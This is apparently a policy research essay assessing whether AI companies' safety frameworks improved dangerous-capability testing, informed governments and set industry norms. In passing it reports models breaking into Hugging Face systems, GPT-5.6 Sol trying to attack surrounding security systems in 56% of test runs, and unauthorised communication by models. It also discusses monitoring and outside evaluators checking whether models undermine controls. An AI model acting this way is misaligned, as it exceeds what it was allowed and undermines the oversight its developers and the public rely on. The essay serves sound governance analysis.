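The safeguards report is closer to an indirect effect. To explain to Anthropic's board and the public why the company believed it had met the ASL-3 standard, staff had to gather information from across the company, and Karnofsky says this gave them a much better idea of where their case was weakest. Later, when someone proposed to exempt a customer or alter a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. If Karnofsky's account is right, the report gave staff a reason to avoid changes that would raise risk, even where no rule forbade them.

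This kind of pressure works only on changes that people know they are making. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Because nobody had noticed the gap, nobody had to justify it in an update to the safeguards report. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these with another model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

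Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, which makes a very large file harder to steal. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security should achieve. Some thought it should stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits.

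Karnofsky is also unsure whether robustness to these particular jailbreaks was worth all the effort. A somewhat weaker defence across more topics might have done more good. The account is therefore evidence that a framework can make a large company work on something it would otherwise have neglected. It is weaker evidence that the company chose the right thing, and it provides very little evidence about whether the company's testers became better at measuring danger.

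### Tests and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's Astra model is a clearer example of test results changing a decision. After combining the latest evaluation results with expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The next day, it announced that it was pausing some of its work with the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

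The follow-up tests show some of the skill that such a decision requires. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built an internal version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. A company with only the public benchmark would have had no good way to tell whether the perfect score reflected skill or answers seen in training.

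The path from testers to decision-makers has also failed at OpenAI. Casar, a US congressman, wrote in a 2026 letter to Anthropic that, according to OpenAI's own report on a security incident, an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models as early as late May but had not escalated its significance. More testers would not have helped unless one of them had recognised what the behaviour meant and told someone with the authority to act.

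The cost of this work is hard to compare between companies, partly because figures for safeguards can be mistaken for figures for testing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. That extra computing is mainly for catching and stopping bad behaviour during use, so the estimate is of little help in working out how much OpenAI spends on finding out what a new model can do.

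### Would the testing have grown anyway?

Developers were testing models for dangerous abilities before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, set out a general case for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

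Frameworks therefore can't have created this kind of testing. To some extent testing led to frameworks, since people who had tested GPT-4 went on to propose them. Frameworks may still have made testing grow faster, or tied it more closely to decisions.

Companies also have other reasons to test. At OpenAI, an embarrassing incident was enough to prompt a new test. After its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, the company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and used them to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June 2026.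 A head of product there told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

The Mythos release fits two explanations equally well. Anthropic may have built its testing skills to satisfy the framework and then used them on a danger the framework didn't cover, which would be the kind of indirect benefit that proponents describe. Or it may test for whatever looks dangerous, with or without a policy.

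Anthropic's revisions to its policy are better evidence that a framework changed the testers' work. The early version required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company lengthened this interval to six months because, according to the policy's list of changes, the old schedule had forced teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped a rule that testers should use a fixed share of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, since such specific methods could become outdated. Commercial interest or public concern might have led Anthropic to test its models, but would not easily explain a schedule that its own staff found counterproductive.

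This is fairly strong evidence that the policy had an influence, and it suggests harm as well as benefit. Until the revision, the policy probably increased the number of tests while slowing the development of better ones. Capacity would have appeared to grow if it were measured by the number of evaluations.

### Pressure to stay below a threshold

The main objection to this route is that a framework can damage the judgement it is meant to improve. If a company must halt its most valuable work when a model crosses a threshold, everyone who assesses the model knows that a positive finding would trigger the halt. Even honest assessors may then demand stronger proof of danger than they would otherwise, or choose the more convenient reading of an ambiguous test.

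Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic's first policy had no adequate way to hold the company accountable if it wrongly placed a dangerous model at a lower safety level. Kasirzadeh also warned that companies seeking to avoid stricter rules could manipulate poorly justified definitions of catastrophe, and proposed financial obligations linked to the accuracy of a company's classifications.

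According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, seemed to call for protecting model weights against states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within the expected two years or so without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. This led to what Karnofsky calls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls but, having taken part in the assessments, is poorly placed to rule that out. The testimony about pressure also supports the change that Karnofsky wanted.

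The pressure to avoid a positive finding should depend on how much the finding would burden the company. ASL-3 was manageable for Anthropic, which activated it without proof that Opus 4 needed it. The Critical finding on Astra was a heavier burden for OpenAI, which says that the stricter security standards it adopted in response to both the finding and the Hugging Face incident brought great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI made the finding anyway, which counts against the idea that companies will always find a way to stay below a burdensome threshold. Still, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release less than four weeks after first announcing its concern, so this was an easier test than a finding that might have stopped work for years.

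### Risk reports and the safety roadmap

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated the assessment of risk from the consequences of a bad finding. Karnofsky argues that the old list of thresholds and safeguards was meant to serve three purposes at once: setting out what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing the company's own models in public, and pushing the company to improve. Recommendations for the whole industry now serve the first purpose, Risk Reports the second, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap the third. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, so a bad finding in a Risk Report no longer triggers an automatic halt. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier to be honest.

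Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It describes the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and at least 200 employees receive an unredacted version, so they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require a review, either public or private.

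METR (2026) reviewed one section of the first report, from February 2026, before any such requirement applied. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

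So removing the automatic halt was not enough to make the analysis sound. The miscount made the results look more reassuring, though one error isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's staff still favored reassuring results. The review shows the value of giving outsiders enough access to find such errors.

In its second report, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" in February to "low", as The Next Web recounts. It also raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. A review that Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model write from internal messages and documents describes that decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of these reports but changed position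 in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic had revealed so much voluntarily.

Karnofsky predicted this candour, but the reports can't yet establish the reason for it. Raising a rating from "very low" to "low" requires very little of Anthropic. The pressure may also have shifted from the test results to the wording of the thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain groups to make them. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, a change it says better reflects the danger it has in mind. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in the August report that its models may significantly help such groups but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. thezvi considers the new scenario a reasonable main concern but worries about considering only that one. More generally,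 thezvi expects leading companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

A more basic problem is that models are improving faster than the tests, so a company can keep the same testers and still lose some of its ability to measure danger. Anthropic admitted in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

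The roadmap lists dated goals against which Anthropic publicly marks its own progress. One goal concerned testing safeguards rather than dangerous abilities. Anthropic wanted an automated system that found more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one to two days to do work that had taken people weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline.

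Anthropic also changed other goals. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of its ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on a long list of ordinary security improvements. Karnofsky feared that the old policy had crowded out this kind of work, so the looser design may have led to a better decision in this case. In October, the company retired a goal on checking that Claude follows its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. It had done most of the work but had tested its own arguments less extensively than intended. A company that can revise its own roadmap will make some sensible changes and some convenient ones, and readers cannot always tell which are which from the published explanations.

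### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be budgets and staff lists for the testing teams, starting before September 2023. If Anthropic's spending on tests was already growing at the same rate before its policy, the policy probably added little capacity. If managers refused a team's request for more people but later approved a similar request that cited a particular threshold as the reason, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the policy added capacity. The same records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic was unusual.

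To find out whether results changed decisions, an investigator would need the release plans from before and after each important test. Minutes of the discussions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet could show how much weight Anthropic's leaders gave to the proxy tasks and to their general expectation of progress. Drafts of risk assessments would help show whether pressure affected the ratings. If ratings regularly fell between the testers' first draft and the executives' final version, and fell most where a high rating would have been expensive, the objection would be hard to answer.

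Comparing testing for biological weapons with testing for cyberattacks could also help, because OpenAI has thresholds for both, while Anthropic has them only for biological weapons. If thresholds drive testing, the ratio of biology testing to cyberattack testing should have grown more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The investigator would have to allow for differences in how quickly each company's models improved in each subject. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures changed what it would otherwise have done.

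## Giving governments information they would not otherwise have

A company's test results can lower risk more widely if they reach a government, because governments can set rules for every developer and protect systems that no AI company runs. For this to work, the company has to learn something from its tests, a government has to receive the information, officials have to understand it, and they have to act differently because of it. A framework can help with the first two steps by making a company run a test and report the result, but it has little influence over the last two.

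Public documents are the simplest way to pass information on. They include the frameworks themselves, Anthropic's Risk Reports, and system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their abilities, tests and safeguards. Some system cards appear in the legislative record of California's SB 53. Rivals and attackers can read public documents too, so companies leave out the most sensitive details. A company can share more by telling officials in confidence, as SB 53 now requires in some cases, but then nobody outside can check whether it told them everything. A company can also let outside evaluators examine its models and records. If the evaluators work for a government or publish their findings, officials no longer have to rely on the company's account alone.

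### Thresholds as public signals

Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would work as an alarm. One had a chance to do so in May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3 and announced it publicly with a report on the safeguards. By February 2026, however, Anthropic had concluded that using thresholds to build consensus "did not play out in practice", although it saw some effect.

The main difficulty was that Anthropic could truthfully announce only that its tests had not ruled out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. That was enough reason for the company to apply the safeguards, since it could do so at a reasonable cost. A government deciding whether to impose costs on a whole industry will usually want stronger evidence.

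A company can't easily use one threshold both to trigger early precautions and to convince a government that a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company applies safeguards once it sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, while the government acts only at 60%. If tests indicate a 30% chance, the company will act and the government won't, even if they agree about the evidence. Raising the company's threshold to 60% would make an announcement that a model had crossed it more persuasive, but the company would run a considerable risk before it applied any safeguards.

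Anthropic calls the range between these points a "zone of ambiguity", and the wet-lab trial it supported tried to resolve that ambiguity. Unlike quick written tests, such a trial can show whether a model's help makes a practical difference, because participants do real laboratory work. But the trial's results were also ambiguous, and they came after newer models had appeared.

That delay matters less when a trial finds that an older model gives dangerous help, because a newer and more capable model probably does too. A finding that the older model gives no such help is only weak evidence about its successor. A clear finding of dangerous help could therefore have given Anthropic the case it wanted despite the delay.

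Anthropic also blames politics. It says governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had yet to make meaningful progress at the US federal level. Officials might have ignored even much better evidence in that climate. The two explanations can't be separated using the ASL-3 case, because the evidence was weak and the politics were unfavourable at the same time.

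OpenAI announced a stronger finding in September 2026, when it said that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful cyber capabilities. Cyber abilities are easier to demonstrate than biological ones, because an official can watch an attack on a test system succeed or fail. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors of their growth while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. A sceptical official could therefore take a threshold announcement as a warning or as an advertisement for a very capable product.

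Thresholds for AI that automates research can also be ambiguous. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the August 2026 report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If experts with this much access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is unlikely to work as a warning for officials who see only the public version.

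### Testing agreements with government institutes

A government can rely less on companies' announcements by testing models itself. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then a new federal body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These allowed it to assess the risks and capabilities of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development.

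The US institute's access came directly from these agreements, not from the companies' frameworks. Both companies had frameworks by then, which may have made them more willing to sign. But Google DeepMind had also published one, in May 2024, and was not part of the August agreements, so a framework was not enough to produce an agreement at that point. Companies also did not need a framework to give outsiders access, since OpenAI had given an outside group early access to GPT-4 before any framework existed.

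Frameworks may have influenced what the institutes tested. The subjects the institutes chose overlap with the areas in OpenAI's framework. This overlap could mean that officials took their list of dangers from the companies, but it fits equally well with both groups having consulted the same experts. Early drafts of the institutes' test plans could help decide between these explanations, especially if they cited a company's threshold as the reason for a test.

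Testing shortly before release also has limits. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that outsiders who examine only the final version of a model miss dangers that arise during development or internal use. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident happened at that earlier stage, so even a very good test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A government institute that can examine the model but not those procedures would learn little about these risks.

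### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The best-documented case of a company disclosure followed by government action concerns weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported them to the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

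On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use (SI stands for "super intelligence"). They called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rely on different mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

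In December, the intelligence agencies said that disclosures from AI companies had prompted their advice. This is unusually direct evidence that information from the companies reached a government and influenced it. In an earlier joint warning about AI-powered cyberattacks, intelligence agencies said that the danger was months away, not years, but did not refer to any particular AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Company disclosures might have prompted that warning too, but its text does not show whether they did.

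It is less certain that the government explained the danger well. The NSA also issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The three bodies together had found no immediate and widespread threat, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two positions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements.

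Officials could still act quickly because the federal standards agency, NIST, had already published post-quantum standards that the weaknesses don't affect. The government only had to urge people to adopt them sooner. The ASL-3 announcement came with no ready remedy. A government that believed Anthropic about biological weapons would still have had to work out what to require of other developers and find political support for it.

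The disclosure may have been ordinary vulnerability disclosure rather than a result of the frameworks. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately to whoever can fix them before telling the public. In their joint statement, the companies describe testing cryptography as best practice in that field and don't mention their frameworks.

Anthropic's behaviour a few months earlier also fits the rival explanation. In July 2026 its researchers used Claude to find an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, and the company published both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). This matches common practice among security researchers, who publish harmless flaws and withhold dangerous ones. According to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*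 (2026), OpenAI had published a five-stage plan in October for handling software flaws found by AI, in which the people who maintain the software decide who learns first. A weakness in mathematics has no maintainer, so the government was an obvious place to take it.

OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cybersecurity and Anthropic's has none, yet both companies tested their models on cryptography and reported what they found. If thresholds had driven the disclosure, one would expect OpenAI to have been more likely to make it. Two companies are too few to rule out an effect of thresholds, and frameworks may have contributed indirectly by helping to build the teams that ran the tests. The companies say that they test cryptographic skill partly "to learn what they can do before we release them". Frameworks are meant to encourage this habit, but a company worried about its own security would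 have it too. On the present evidence, ordinary vulnerability disclosure explains the December case at least as well as frameworks do, and with fewer assumptions.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same access.

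On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the agreed steps into law over time.

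The accord may inform company boards more than it informs the government, because the auditors send their reports to a committee of each company's board. Officials would benefit directly only if the companies or the auditors shared the findings, or if the planned oversight group could ask for them.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially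 sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and give the public reasoned conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

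The terms of three of these arrangements show how much control the companies keep.

| Evaluator and company | Access | The company's control | What the evaluator may disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Can redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Can request redactions of confidential information, and decides whether to vouch for what staff say | How redactions, or a refusal to vouch, limit its conclusions |
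| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests of alignment | Approves staff and access, can request redactions, and bars publication of results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will learn about internal-only models, but the public and officials who rely on public documents will not. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

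Anthropic cites its September commitment and the White House accord as reasons for its programme, and OpenAI also refers to the accord, so frameworks were not the immediate cause of either programme. However, outsiders had already been reviewing Anthropic's assessments. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report, for which METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. By requiring Risk Reports, Anthropic's framework gave the evaluators a document to check and probably some practice in working with the company, which would have made the later arrangement easier to set up.

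### What companies leave out

One objection to this route is that companies choose what to reveal. A company can publish reassuring results in full, describe alarming ones vaguely and omit unfavorable tests. Officials might then be worse informed than if they had received nothing, because a long report can give them unwarranted confidence.

Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent this, but they may be too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

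Both sides can cite METR's first results under the new arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. An official who reads the assessment has to take much of it on trust, though METR did disclose how much was missing.

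The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Only weeks earlier, METR had published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text or redact any part of it. According to the review, Anthropic removed nothing, but the review was relatively lightweight and the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the Risk Report. Evaluators with greater access learn more that a company will want to keep secret, so the public can learn more from a review even when more of it is redacted.

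Defenders of voluntary disclosure reply that omissions tend to come out later and that companies know this. Anthropic provides at least one good example. Its public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

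The public therefore learned of the difference within about three months, because an outsider had the private report and Anthropic allowed the comparison to appear. The example doesn't support the reply in cases where a company also withholds the evidence from its evaluators or redacts the comparison.

Frameworks can make some omissions easier to notice, because they list in advance the dangers a company will test for. In a hypothetical example, a company publishes every reassuring result and hides every alarming one, and one test in five is alarming. If its framework commits it to testing every model, and readers can rely on this, they can infer an alarming result whenever the company publishes nothing. If the company has made no commitment and tests only 50 of its 100 models, it hides 10 alarming results and also publishes nothing about the 50 untested models. Only 10 of the 60 models without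 a published result, or one in six, had an alarming one, so an official has much less reason to ask questions.

This may be the main way frameworks help inform governments, but it applies only to what a framework names. If Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their cryptographic discoveries to themselves, governments would not have seen a missing entry in a report. A vague commitment also helps less than a precise one. If a company promises to assess biological risk but may choose new tests for each model, it can leave out a test with alarming results and publish one with milder results, and readers will see no gap.

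### What a government could record

A government could find out whether disclosures change its decisions by keeping a dated log. Before opening a company's report, officials would write down how serious they think the danger is and what they plan to do about it. They would do the same after reading it and note what had changed their minds. They should make the first entry in advance because people who have read a report find it hard to remember what they thought before. The log should also list what officials learned in the same period from their own tests, intelligence and the news.

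In the cryptography case, the NSA's migration plans from before the companies' first report would help show whether the disclosures mattered. If the agency already intended to call for a faster switch in December, the disclosures may have changed little apart from the wording. It would be strong evidence that a briefing on the weaknesses mattered if officials cut years from the timetable just after it. Investigators would also have to consider what would have happened if one company had stayed silent. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, so the government might have learned of at least some of the weaknesses from the other company.

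This would establish the role of frameworks only if the log also recorded why the company made its report. An official could ask whether the company was following its framework, a vulnerability disclosure policy, a testing agreement or a law, and request the internal document that prompted the decision. Where government institutes test the same models as the developer, their staff could also complete their own assessment before seeing the company's results, then reassess afterwards. Any difference between the two judgements would show what the disclosure had added.

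## Setting norms across the industry

A norm is a practice that companies follow partly because other companies follow it and expect the same of them. AI developers all buy specialised chips, but this isn't a norm, because they need the chips for training and would keep buying them if a rival stopped. Obeying a law isn't following a norm either, because the company answers to a regulator rather than to its peers. A company that follows a practice as a norm becomes more likely to drop it when others do, which distinguishes norms from these other cases.

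Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework whatever their rivals do, so evidence of a norm now has to come from practices that go further than the law. OpenAI has made its own such practices easier to identify by keeping them in its Preparedness Framework and explaining its legal compliance in a separate document.

### The "race to the top"

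Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how one company's example might influence others. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

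For frameworks to lower risk in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Rivals notice the practice.
2. They copy it because a competitor has it.
3. They copy the part that lowers risk, and not just the name or format.
4. They keep it when it becomes costly.

Rivals almost certainly notice frameworks, because they are public and METR and others compare them in detail. Amodei's account supports the claim that rivals then take an interest. But his company gains from looking influential, and outsiders can't check the account because he doesn't name the practices or the rivals. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it.

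Recruits and journalists can only press for what they can see. They can easily tell whether a company has a framework, but not whether its testers try hard to draw out a model's abilities. Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now expects a few companies with committed staff to do good things in the spirit of their policies, and the others to match the visible parts of that work. If he is right, a framework at a company without such staff may do little until another company sets an example.

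Amodei writes that being ahead speeds up the field, but that the leading company also has the most influence on the others. A leader that fell behind because it adopted a practice would therefore have less influence to get others to adopt it.

### Who adopted a framework, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. A few days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signatories included those three companies, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in China.

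Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also promised internal accountability and some openness towards outsiders, including governments.

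METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline. The nine newer ones came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve companies had signed the commitments, but so had eight others not on METR's list, including Mistral, Samsung and Z.ai. METR made the count just before SB 53 took effect, so it shows fairly clearly what companies did without a legal duty in California.

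METR also recorded which of nine elements each framework contained. Comparing the three early adopters with the nine later ones shows which elements the later companies adopted.

| Element | First three companies | Nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability arrangements | 3 | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 3 | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 8 |
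| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Intention to draw out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |

Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements in their frameworks. The others tended to omit the elements most likely to produce an unwelcome test result or stop valuable work, as one would expect if pressure acts mainly on the visible parts of a framework. Some of the later companies may have had less need for these elements, since not all of them build the most capable models. But all nine later companies had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or afterwards, and so had promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control. Four of the twelve frameworks nevertheless contain no conditions for halting development.

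For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold in METR's comparison concerned help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's "High" level similarly includes help to a "medium-skilled actor", with a science education as the example. The resemblance could reflect copying or advice from the same experts. Frameworks that share an element can still differ in substance, however. For example, companies measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

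Companies have sometimes made opposite choices about which dangers their frameworks cover. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from the dangers its framework tracks, saying it would handle manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. But Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers harmful manipulation. Any pressure to have a framework doesn't seem to settle which dangers the framework should cover.

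### Imitation or a common cause

Anthropic counts the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the successes of its own policy. OpenAI did publish its framework three months after Anthropic. But the British government had meanwhile asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and that request may also have influenced OpenAI.

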